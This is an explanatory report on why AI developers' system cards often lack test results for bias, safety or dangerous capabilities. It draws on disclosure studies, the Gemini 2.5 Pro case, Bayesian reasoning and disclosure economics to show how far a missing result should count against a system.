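# Judging AI system properties that were never measured at release

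## What is left unmeasured at release, and why

Artificial intelligence (AI) models acquire most of their behaviour by training on data, so developers learn what a new model can do, and what it will do unasked, largely by testing it. They test a model before releasing it and publish some of the results, which buyers, regulators and researchers use to decide whether to adopt, permit or study it. The published results never cover every property of a system, meaning anything about it that a test could establish, such as its score in mathematics, its resistance to misuse or its tendency to flatter the user. If a property has no published result on the day of release, for whatever reason, the system has a gap there.

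An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained component, and the software, safeguards and interface through which people use it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) defines an evaluation as a systematic assessment of how a model behaves in context. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks, data and scoring rules, which allows comparison between models or between years. For example, the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives each model problems in laboratory protocols to troubleshoot and scores it by the share it gets right. Other evaluations have no fixed questions, such as red-teaming, in which testers try whatever prompts they can devise to trick a model into dangerous output.

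Developers report their tests in a system card (or model card), which also describes the model's uses and limits and usually appears at release. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, say that this practice puts evidence behind a developer's safety claims and lets outsiders examine the methods. Testing by the developer is called first-party evaluation, and testing by anyone else, whether a university, a rival or a government institute, is called third-party evaluation. An outsider with access to a model can measure most things that show in its answers. Energy use, training costs and the working conditions of the people who label data don't show in the answers, and Reuel and colleagues regard the developer as the only authoritative source on them.

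Tests also differ in whether they measure a capability, which is what a system can do, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do in use. A model may be able to write convincing falsehoods but seldom do so unless a user asks. Measuring a capability requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing effort and tuning to get the model's best performance. A low score may reflect weak elicitation as easily as a weak model. Measuring a propensity requires conditions close to ordinary use, and the result can change when the developer changes a filter or an instruction. A model card can therefore report many capability scores without measuring any propensity.

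### Five kinds of gap

A gap can arise in five ways:

- no test for the property existed;
- a test existed, and the developer did not run it;
- the developer ran the test and did not publish the result, or published it late;
- the developer ran the test on another version or configuration of the model;
- the developer promised one assessment and put a different one in its place.

A buyer can ask a developer for a result it has on file, but if nobody has measured the property, getting a result requires a new test.

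A reader can rarely tell from the system card alone which kind applies. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 release reports using a guide that included a rule for any report that openly declared a missing test, and they never had to apply that rule. The reader therefore has to consult other records, and their dates matter as much as their contents.

An evaluator can check a claim that no test existed for a property by comparing the system's release date with the publication dates of benchmarks for that property. This is worth checking because people in the field make the claim loosely. One university researcher told Reuel and colleagues that bias depends heavily on context and that there are no evaluations for it, yet Reuel and colleagues' dataset holds 465 third-party entries on bias. The researcher may well have meant that no existing test is good enough. That is a reasonable complaint, but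 the developer could still have run an imperfect test and published the result with caveats. Reuel and colleagues do attribute the sparse reporting on privacy and on data and moderation labour to a lack of reliable methods.

Some benchmarks also stop being maintained. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* revisited three Chinese safety benchmarks to check whether their makers had kept them up to date. A later issue of the newsletter, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, recalled that only one of them, from a government-affiliated institute, had stood out for regular updates. A model released after a benchmark's last update may have no score on it, even though the questions still exist.

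It is harder to establish that a developer did not run an available test, since this means proving a negative. The best evidence is an admission, as when OpenAI acknowledged that it had no launch test for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. Without an admission, a reader can compare the new card with the cards of earlier models and with the developer's own published testing policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shortens the search by listing the dangerous-capability tests that each company describes, with page references to the cards, so that anyone can look up a blank entry and confirm that the company described no test.

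Such a search often ends without an answer. The model card for DeepSeek's V3.2, an openly downloadable model released in December 2025, mentioned no safety evaluations. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* concluded that the company did not appear to have tested the model before release, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run the tests and not published the results. That caveat is right, because the omission from the card fits both explanations equally well.

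Evidence that a result exists but is unpublished usually comes from outside the card. A spokesperson may say that testing took place without giving a number, or a regulator may require companies to submit tests. The best evidence that a result arrived late is an archived copy of the card from release day, because developers revise cards after release and a later copy may include results that the original lacked. However, xAI released Grok 4 without a card, and OpenAI declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it did not class as a frontier model. Third parties sometimes record which results are missing. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, noted in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that the developer had reported no results on agent security, and then supplied its own.

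Readers can easily miss that a result comes from another version or configuration, since the card does contain a number. The methods section is the place to check. STREAM, the reporting checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three cards from spring 2025, covers the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation techniques. None of the three cards gave full details of elicitation. One of them, the card for OpenAI's o3, shows how a test's format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test in an easier form, in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the recommended form, which requires the full set of correct answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier form may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI stated which format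 it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so OpenAI wasn't concealing anything, but a reader of the card alone would have concluded that the newer model had made no progress in virology. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the question concerned a related model rather than a test format.

To detect a replaced assessment, a reader needs two versions of the developer's safety policy, the one in force when the developer made the promise and the one in force at release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it assesses before a release. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), the update removed persuasion, a model's ability to manipulate people or convince them of false claims, from the risks the company would assess. A card can be complete under the new framework without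 a result that a reader of the old one would expect, and it may not mention the change.

### A late card: Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how difficult it can be to classify a gap before it is filled. Google released the model in late March 2025 without a model card, while calling it its most capable yet and claiming that it led on common benchmarks. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compare the omission with three sets of promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on the safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing of major releases that advanced the state of the art. It made similar pledges under the G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

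On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the reporters that the company had tested the model before release, including through what it called assurance evaluations, and that documentation was coming. None had appeared a week later, but a six-page card was out by 17 April, about three weeks after the launch. Google called the model a "preview", said a fuller technical report would follow with the final version, and denied breaking its commitments.

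Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, found the card meagre. It lacked key safety results, such as details of red-teaming for bioweapon instructions. Kahn and Nolan report that he offered two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, or even since. Or it might have done the tests but adopted a new policy of holding the results until the model reached all its users.

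Google's statement of 2 April weakly supports the policy explanation. It establishes that some testing preceded the launch, but not whether that testing included the tests missing from the card. The "preview" label and the promise of a later report also support this explanation. Reed and colleagues date the full report to 27 June 2025, three months after the launch. A policy of holding results back would explain that delay, but so would testing that ended in May. Distinguishing the two explanations requires both the dates of the test runs and the exact version tested.

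The delay mattered whichever explanation is true. The June report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on chemical and biological benchmarks but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test is uneven because the experts had taken the harder form. People had been using the preview since March without the benchmark results or the comparison with experts.

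Google also told Kahn and Nolan that it would issue its more complete safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that versions Google fine-tunes for uses such as coding or cybersecurity would then have no results of their own, even though these can behave quite differently from the base model. A reader of a family report would therefore have to check which model in the family Google had tested.

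### How common the gaps are

The broadest count so far covers social impact rather than dangerous capabilities. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers issued at a model's release and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored each from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A report got 0 if it had nothing on a dimension, 1 for a vague mention ("we check for bias"), 2 for a concrete result with little account of the method, and 3 if it described the method well enough for a reader to understand the result and its context. On environmental and financial costs, a report could get 1 just for giving technical details, such as the type of chip, from which an outsider could estimate the cost.

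First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. Part of the gap arises because a release report scored 0 on every dimension it left out, whereas a third-party study entered the dataset only if it had evaluated something. The first-party average also seems to include reports that developers issued after release, since academic developers had the highest release-day average of any sector, at 0.77, and industry averaged 0.56. A fairer comparison excludes the zeros, which leaves about a third of the entries for release-day reports. These average roughly 1.7 (calculated from the published tables), between a vague mention and a bare result, so developers' reports score well below third-party evaluations even on the dimensions they address.

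The missing entries measure the gaps more directly. For each dimension, the table shows how many of the 186 release reports had nothing on it.

| Dimension | Reports with nothing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data and content moderation labour | 171 | 92% |
| Privacy and data protection | 154 | 83% |
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 125 | 67% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 121 | 65% |
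| Environmental costs | 109 | 59% |
| Financial costs | 100 | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50% |

Third parties fill these gaps unevenly. They produced 1,388 entries on sensitive content but none on moderation labour, which outsiders can examine only if the developer discloses information about it. They also concentrate on prominent models from the United States and China, so gaps are more likely to remain for less popular models.

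Reporting on the environment and on bias has declined. The average score for reporting environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. Meta reported bias evaluations in some detail for OPT, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release, and Reuel and colleagues observed similar trends at Google and Anthropic. The environmental decline is more informative, because developers who once published such figures evidently knew how to obtain them. Bias reporting declined less steadily, with the average score falling to 0.32 for the 22 models from the second quarter of 2025 and then rising to 1.09 for the 11 models from the next quarter.

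Developers seldom come back to fill a gap. Of the first-party entries in the dataset, 1,302 (87%) date from release and 191 (13%) from later. But the 1,302 entries cover seven dimensions for each of 186 reports, including blanks, and only 429 of them contain anything. If every later entry holds a result, later publication accounts for nearly a third of the results developers reported. The later results also tended to be more thorough. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out 18 months after the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large came out six to 18 months after those models. By then, many users had already chosen which model to use.

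These scores measure how much a report discloses, so a detailed account of a poor test can still earn a 3. The scorers were sixteen volunteers, but on a sample that two people scored independently, they gave the same mark 85% of the time.

To find out why developers leave so much out, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. An employee of one company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company plays down bias in the current political climate. Someone at another company said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". A company evaluator said that most of the dimensions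 lack meaningful evaluations and that new ones take a great deal of time to design, and an interviewee at a non-profit pointed to a shortage of research staff. Firms that rent computing power may not know where the data centre is, which makes emissions hard to work out. Sensitive content gets more attention, by these accounts, because toxic output embarrasses a company and its customers, so corporate risk management already covers it.

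These answers suggest different kinds of gap, since a company that fears looking bad may be withholding a figure, while one with no staff for the work probably never produced one. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and those people's contacts, and all ten were based in the United States, Canada, France or the United Kingdom. The answers therefore show that such motives exist, but not how common each one is.

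A newer count covers safety results in the narrower sense, but only for China. In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published a review of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 releases (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. Nine of these (1.1% of all releases) had one at or before launch, and the other 22 had one only afterwards. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

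SemiAnalysis's figures are low largely because of how it counted. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the researchers listed 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general assurances of safe training, and they did not apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. If a company released a model in ten sizes, tested only the largest and published the result, SemiAnalysis would record a result for one release in ten. Reuel and colleagues, who treat a family launched together as a single release, would record one release with a result. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies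 name and divide their versions differently.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so we cannot tell from its 3.6% figure how far China lags. Reuel and colleagues provide the closest comparison, though it covers only social impact. Their release-day averages are 0.31 for Chinese developers and 0.72 for American ones. By that measure, Chinese developers disclose less than American developers, who do not disclose much either.

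Companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, stresses that the review measured public disclosure, not whether the companies had tested their models internally. Unpublished results are likely for content tests in China. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains that Chinese companies have to run a battery of tests and submit the results to regulators, and that the overwhelming majority of the effort goes into political and social content. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, also finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. So when a Chinese consumer product has no published result on harmful content, it is more likely that the company ran a test and did not publish it than that it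 ran none.

The same inference does not apply to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to a model's escape from human control. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules deal mainly with applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess these risks based on a model's capabilities. The firm also says that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests in all three areas. It is not known whether the companies ran such tests privately.

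## Deciding whether a missing test counts against a system

A missing test result counts against a system only to the extent that results are missing more often for bad systems than for good ones. Here, "missing" means only that no result for the property has been published. If developers leave out a result equally often for weak and strong models, a reader learns nothing about the model from the omission. If they leave it out mainly for weak models, the omission is evidence that the model is weak, and a larger difference makes that evidence stronger.

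### The arithmetic of silence

Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives this rule an exact form. Call a system failing if it would fail a proper test of the property, and passing if it would pass. An assessor needs a starting estimate of failure, P(fail), which usually comes from a reference class, meaning a group of comparable systems that someone has tested. The assessor also needs the share of failing systems that are silent, P(silent | fail), and the share of passing systems that are silent, P(silent | pass). The theorem then gives

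P(fail | silent) = P(silent | fail) × P(fail) / P(silent)

where P(silent) is the share of all systems, failing and passing, without a published result. Writing the same equation for passing systems and dividing the first by the second removes P(silent):

P(fail | silent) / P(pass | silent) = [P(fail) / P(pass)] × [P(silent | fail) / P(silent | pass)]

The left side is the odds of failure after the assessor learns that the test is missing, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the missing test changes those odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

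Suppose 20 of 100 comparable systems would fail a test, and developers publish nothing for 18 of those 20. The table shows how much a missing result counts against a system, depending on how many of the 80 passing systems also have no published result.

| Silence among passing systems | Silent and failing | Silent and passing | Chance that a silent system would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
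| 60% | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| 90% | 18 | 72 | 20% |

The first row might describe an established test that nearly every developer with a good result publishes. In the last row, developers are equally likely to withhold good and bad results, so a missing result is not evidence about quality. The limiting case is a property for which no test existed, where no developer has a result to publish and the estimate stays at 20%. Developers of failing systems withhold their results equally often in all three rows, so to estimate the ratio an assessor has to ask whether a developer would have published a good result as well as whether one would have withheld a bad result.

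The starting estimate also needs care, because developers' published results are a poor source for it. In the middle row, developers publish results for 34 systems, and only two of those fail. An assessor who took this 6% as the failure rate and applied the likelihood ratio of 1.5 would estimate about a 9% chance of failure for a system with no published result, when the true figure is 27%. The reference class should come from someone who tested systems whether or not their developers published results, such as a university group or a government institute.

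### The ceiling where nearly everyone is silent

When silence is common, the mathematics limits how much it can reveal, whatever the developers' motives. The probability that a system is both failing and silent cannot exceed the probability that it is failing. Dividing both by P(silent) gives

P(fail | silent) ≤ P(fail) / P(silent)

with equality when every failing system is silent. In the SemiAnalysis count that The Indian Express reported, 813 of 857 Chinese releases had no safety disclosure. At a failure rate of 20%, about 171 of the 857 would fail. Even if all 171 were among the silent releases, they would make up 21% of them. Silence can therefore raise a 20% estimate by one percentage point at most.

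The same reasoning applied to passing systems gives a lower bound. If none of the passing releases published a result, failures would make up 1 − 0.80/0.949, or about 16%, of the releases without one. Even without knowing why these companies published so little, an assessor can say that a missing result leaves a 20% estimate of failure between 16% and 21%.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, are a second case. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 agents, of which 25 disclose no internal safety results. Non-disclosure can therefore raise a 20% starting estimate to at most 24%.

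A low ceiling doesn't make the systems safe. If the assessor has reason to think that 60% of the Chinese releases would fail, the estimate for a release with no published result can be as high as 63%, and nearly all of that comes from the starting estimate. A buyer may also reject a system with an estimated 20% chance of failure because that is too high for the purpose. The buyer would then be rejecting it because nobody has reduced the risk by testing, and wouldn't need to suppose that the developer is hiding anything.

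The ceiling also depends on the comparison group. If a developer has published a particular test for nine of its last ten models, the silence rate in that group is only 10%, and the formula sets no limit below 100%. A missing result can therefore be informative when an assessor compares the model with the developer's own record, even if it is nearly worthless in a comparison with the whole market. For the narrower comparison, the starting estimate and the silence rate must both come from the developer's own models, which are often too few to give a reliable figure for either.

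### Why good results should come out, and why many don't

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave an argument for assuming the worst when a seller discloses nothing. Economists call it unraveling. Suppose that products have a quality from 1 to 5, each equally common, and that every seller knows its product's quality, can prove it, can publish the proof for free and wants buyers to think highly of the product. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. Once they do, buyers expect a 2 from the remaining products, so sellers with a 3 publish too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 also publish. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain, so buyers can conclude that any product without published proof is of the lowest quality.

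Under this argument, every system that would pass has a published result, so by Bayes' theorem a system without one is certain to fail. The ceiling allows this because only one product in five then lacks a published result. If 95% of releases lack one, either nearly all of them are of the worst quality or the argument's assumptions do not hold, and several of those assumptions plainly do not hold for AI.

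Publishing a result may itself harm the seller. Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that a seller then discloses only a result good enough to outweigh that loss. Suppose quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and publishing loses the seller the equivalent of 10 points. A seller at the disclosure threshold t gets t − 10 by publishing and t/2, the average of everything below the threshold, by staying silent. These are equal at t = 20, so products with unpublished results average 10, rather than the 0 expected if publishing carried no loss. If the loss rises to 30 points, the threshold rises to 60 and the average to 30. For an AI developer, the harm could come from test details that reveal a training method to competitors, or from information on a dangerous capability that would help someone misuse it. The more a developer would lose by publishing a full report, the weaker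 the case for assuming the worst.

Buyers may also doubt whether the seller has a result at all. Ronald Dye (1985) showed that sellers with poor results can then hide among those with none. If a quarter of sellers have no result, the scale still runs from 0 to 100 and publication is still free, sellers with results below about 33 stay silent. Half of the silent sellers have no result, and their products average 50. The other half are withholding results that average 17. A buyer who cannot tell the two groups apart should expect 33, which is well below the overall average of 50 but well above zero.

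DeepSeek's V3.2 meets Dye's condition because outsiders could not tell whether the company had skipped safety tests or withheld the results, as Transformer acknowledged. How much a missing result should change the estimate depends on how many comparable developers run the test. Suppose the decision to test is unrelated to quality, and developers publish every pass and withhold every failure. If the initial estimate of the chance of failure is 20%, silence raises it to 71% when nine in ten developers run the test, 33% when half do, and 22% when one in ten does. Evidence about whether the test took place is therefore worth looking for even when the score is unavailable.

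A developer can weaken its position by insisting that it ran tests without publishing the results. When critics of the missing Grok 4 card suggested that xAI had not tested for dangerous capabilities, its safety adviser Dan Hendrycks called the suggestion false, Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. A reader who believes him can no longer explain the missing card by a lack of results, and should think it more likely than before that the results were unflattering. But Hendrycks gave no numbers and outsiders could not check his claim, so it should change the reader's estimate less than a dated test record would. xAI may have had other reasons for publishing nothing, including the kind of cost that Verrecchia described.

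A seller can also choose not to test its product. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite (1985) studied sellers who could test their product without buyers seeing whether they had. If the test is cheap and publication is voluntary, buyers don't believe a seller who claims to have no result, so sellers end up testing and publishing. Requiring sellers to publish any results they have can reverse this, because buyers then take silence to mean that no test took place, and a seller who fears a bad result can safely skip the test. Whether buyers can learn anything about quality from this silence depends on what the developer already suspects. A company that skips a test because its previous model did badly is more likely to have another bad model, but skipping it for lack of staff is unrelated to quality.

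Testing costs vary too much for expense to excuse every missing test. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of the Holistic Agentic Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, cost $40,000 for nine models, and that testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 at the model's most efficient setting. The paper's own set of about a hundred everyday tasks costs less than $50 to run in full. A small laboratory can plausibly say it couldn't afford the first two, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing cannot. Such a company may still have too few people who know how to design new tests.

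The last assumption is about readers. Jin, Luca and Martin tested it with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender learns a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or reports nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more when the guess is high, so by the unraveling argument, receivers should take silence to mean a 1.

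The senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying silent. The withheld numbers then average 1.5, so the receivers guess one point too high.

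Because some readers are gullible, senders with a 2 withhold their number along with senders with a 1, so a careful reader shouldn't assume that a missing number is the lowest value. That would still be a smaller mistake than the one the receivers in this example make. Everyone in the experiment also knew that the sender had a single number, so the experiment isolates the readers' error from the problems of cost and missing results. Buyers of AI systems probably find it harder to learn than the players did, since developers seldom publish a missing result later and buyers rarely find out whether their last guess was right.

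### What nobody measures, nobody improves

A property can also be bad because nobody tests it, even when no developer knows or suspects that it is bad. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the employee shifts effort away from the others, and a stronger incentive can make the job as a whole worse. AI developers are in a similar position when customers and journalists compare their models on a handful of benchmarks.

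American crash tests show the effect in a physical product. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner of a car on the driver's side strikes a barrier. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had all earned its top rating, "good", on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a "good" on the passenger's side, and one would have received the lowest rating, "poor". The institute did not choose the seven at random, so the results do not give a rate for all cars, but they show that a product can do well on a measured property and badly on a closely related one for which manufacturers had no rating to earn.

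In Bayes' theorem, this effect changes the starting estimate, while concealment changes the likelihood ratio. No car had a published passenger-side rating, so the missing rating couldn't distinguish one model from another, and the likelihood ratio was 1. But an assessor who used driver-side results as the reference class would have wrongly expected good results from all seven cars. For a property that has never been tested, a better reference class is the first round of results on other properties, from before developers had a reason to prepare for those tests.

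AI developers' incentives are lopsided. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing models in 2025. Of the 15 most popular, ten test mathematics at least in part, three test coding, and none tests safety. The researchers left out model cards, where safety results usually appear, so the list covers what developers advertise, not everything they measure.

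There is some evidence that models are better at what their developers care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 179 models a single capability score and used it to predict results on individual benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that developers often report. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark that none of the eight major developers in the study had reported. However, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, even though Google had not reported it either. The researchers call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, and two benchmarks are too few to show that models do better on a benchmark because their developers report it.

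### Evidence that developers withhold bad scores

Many researchers say that AI developers publish their good results and leave out the bad ones, but few have measured this. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues make the claim and illustrate it with Google's first Gemini paper, which reported 71.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where outside researchers obtained 65.22%. That example concerns a disputed score rather than a missing one. So does the remark by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks. This is evidence of selection, since the weaker scores of other versions were left out, but every benchmark in the results table would still have had a score.

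Developers have a lot of choice in which benchmarks to highlight. The 139 releases that Baack and colleagues studied highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in a single release. The study did not compare the highlighted scores with the omitted ones, although *GardenBench* cites it to support the claim that weak scores go unpublished. A developer may pick a benchmark because its model does well on it, because its customers care about the task, or because its own staff wrote the questions.

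If a benchmark appears in only one of more than a hundred releases, nearly every release omits it, so a reader can infer almost nothing about the other models from its absence. A reader can learn more from a missing result on a widely used benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Someone has to obtain the omitted scores to find out whether they are worse than the published ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 49,865 model-benchmark pairs and found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of them. Results that come only from the developer make up 15.1% of the total for agent benchmarks but 0.8% for safety benchmarks, where independent reporting is more common. Selective reporting may therefore be easier to look for in safety, because outsiders have produced scores that researchers could check where developers reported none.

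#### The Rosetta Stone test

Ho and colleagues got around the shortage of paired results by comparing whole groups of benchmarks. Their model predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

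The researchers then separated the benchmarks on which at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score from those on which none had. If developers tune their models for the benchmarks they report, or report only flattering scores, models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks. Because the unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, the researchers kept only benchmarks created since 2024. That left nine reported benchmarks, to which they added the ten unreported ones with the most scores.

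The capability scale has no natural zero or unit, so each fit needs an anchor, a benchmark whose difficulty and slope are fixed in advance. Two fits are comparable only if they share one. The researchers therefore used the benchmarks as anchors in turn, placing each in both groups, and averaged the differences. (The paper gives the number of anchors as 19 in one place and 20 in another.)

On average, models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. The most capable models had been improving by 0.55 units a year, so this gap equals about a fifth of a year of progress, slightly more than the "sixth" that the paper states. To test whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers divided the benchmarks at random 100 times for each anchor and measured it again. The p-values, which give the probability of a gap at least this large by chance, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37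 and averaged 0.22, so the result is not statistically significant.

With so few benchmarks, however, the test could have missed a fairly large effect. If the gaps from random divisions follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the observed gap would have been significant only at roughly 0.19 units or more in a two-sided test, or 0.26 in a one-sided test. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, that difference would have to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress. This calculation is rough because the p-values come from overlapping sets of benchmarks, but it shows that the study rules out gross inflation and leaves a moderate amount possible. The observed difference was also in the direction that gaming would produce.

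The design is better suited to detecting tuning than selective publication. A benchmark counts as reported once any developer has published one score on it, so it stays in that group even if a company publishes the result for its strongest model and omits it for the next. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the study, runs several of the benchmarks itself, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, and takes scores for others from outside leaderboards. A developer cannot raise its model's average on those benchmarks by withholding scores. Google DeepMind, one of the eight developers, paid for the work and employs two of the five researchers, though the code is public. The benchmarks measure capability, so an assessor cannot use the result to judge whether companies hold back bad findings on safety.

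#### Contrary findings and their limits

The closest finding to the opposite in 2026 comes from research papers rather than company releases. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats gaps in public benchmark tables as informative, meaning that whether a result is missing depends on how good it is. It applies a method from the economist James Heckman to an archive of Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from machine-learning papers. Heckman's method fits one equation for the score and another for whether anyone reported it, then estimates the correlation, ρ, between the parts the equations leave unexplained. A positive ρ means that a score is more likely to be reported when it is better than the machine-learning method's other results would predict.

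For one pair of image-recognition datasets, ρ was 0.87, which points to strong selection of good results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would mean that authors preferred to report their worse results. In eight of 13 fits the estimate hit the limit of 1 or −1, a sign that the method had broken down. To work reliably, the method needs a variable that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself, such as a conference's page limit or a dataset's release date, and the analysis had none. The paper presents its figures as a caution about method, not as an estimate of the bias.

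*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) ran a simpler check on papers that apply AI to scientific problems. Many of these papers do not state what the computation cost, and the worry was that authors omit the figure when it is high. In a sample of 1,122 cases, the check found no relation between whether the cost was stated and whether the AI method had outperformed the alternative (p = 0.814).

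An auditor could copy this design, since it needs only a second property that is known for every system. But it can miss the bias it was meant to detect. Authors may leave out high costs whether or not their method performed well, and the missing cost figures are the ones that would reveal this. Similarly, if an auditor finds that safety test results are missing equally often for strong and weak coding models, developers may still have withheld the bad results.

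### Saturated tests

Sometimes the best systems are the ones with no reported score on a test. A benchmark is saturated when strong models all score so near the top that it no longer separates them, and developers then tend to replace it with a harder one. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared Indian models with leading international ones in August 2026 and found many such gaps. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, had published scores of 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. Agarwal and Jain found no score on either benchmark for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or the other leading models in the survey.

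There is no good reason to think the leading models were worse at these tasks. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.6 scored 94.1 and Sarvam-105B scored 78.7. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7 and Sarvam-105B scored 11.2, both with tools. Agarwal and Jain therefore think a missing score on an older test often reflects a deliberate choice rather than poor performance. They add that a developer may omit a test because of cost or marketing strategy. They ran no tests themselves, so their interpretation rests on the pattern of published scores.

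Bayes' theorem needs no adjustment for saturation, because the likelihood ratio can be below 1. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 systems would fail. If developers leave out the old test for 90% of passing systems but only 40% of failing ones, the systems without a result include 72 that would pass and 8 that would fail. The chance of failure given a missing result is then 10%, down from 20%, so the omission is weak evidence that a system would pass.

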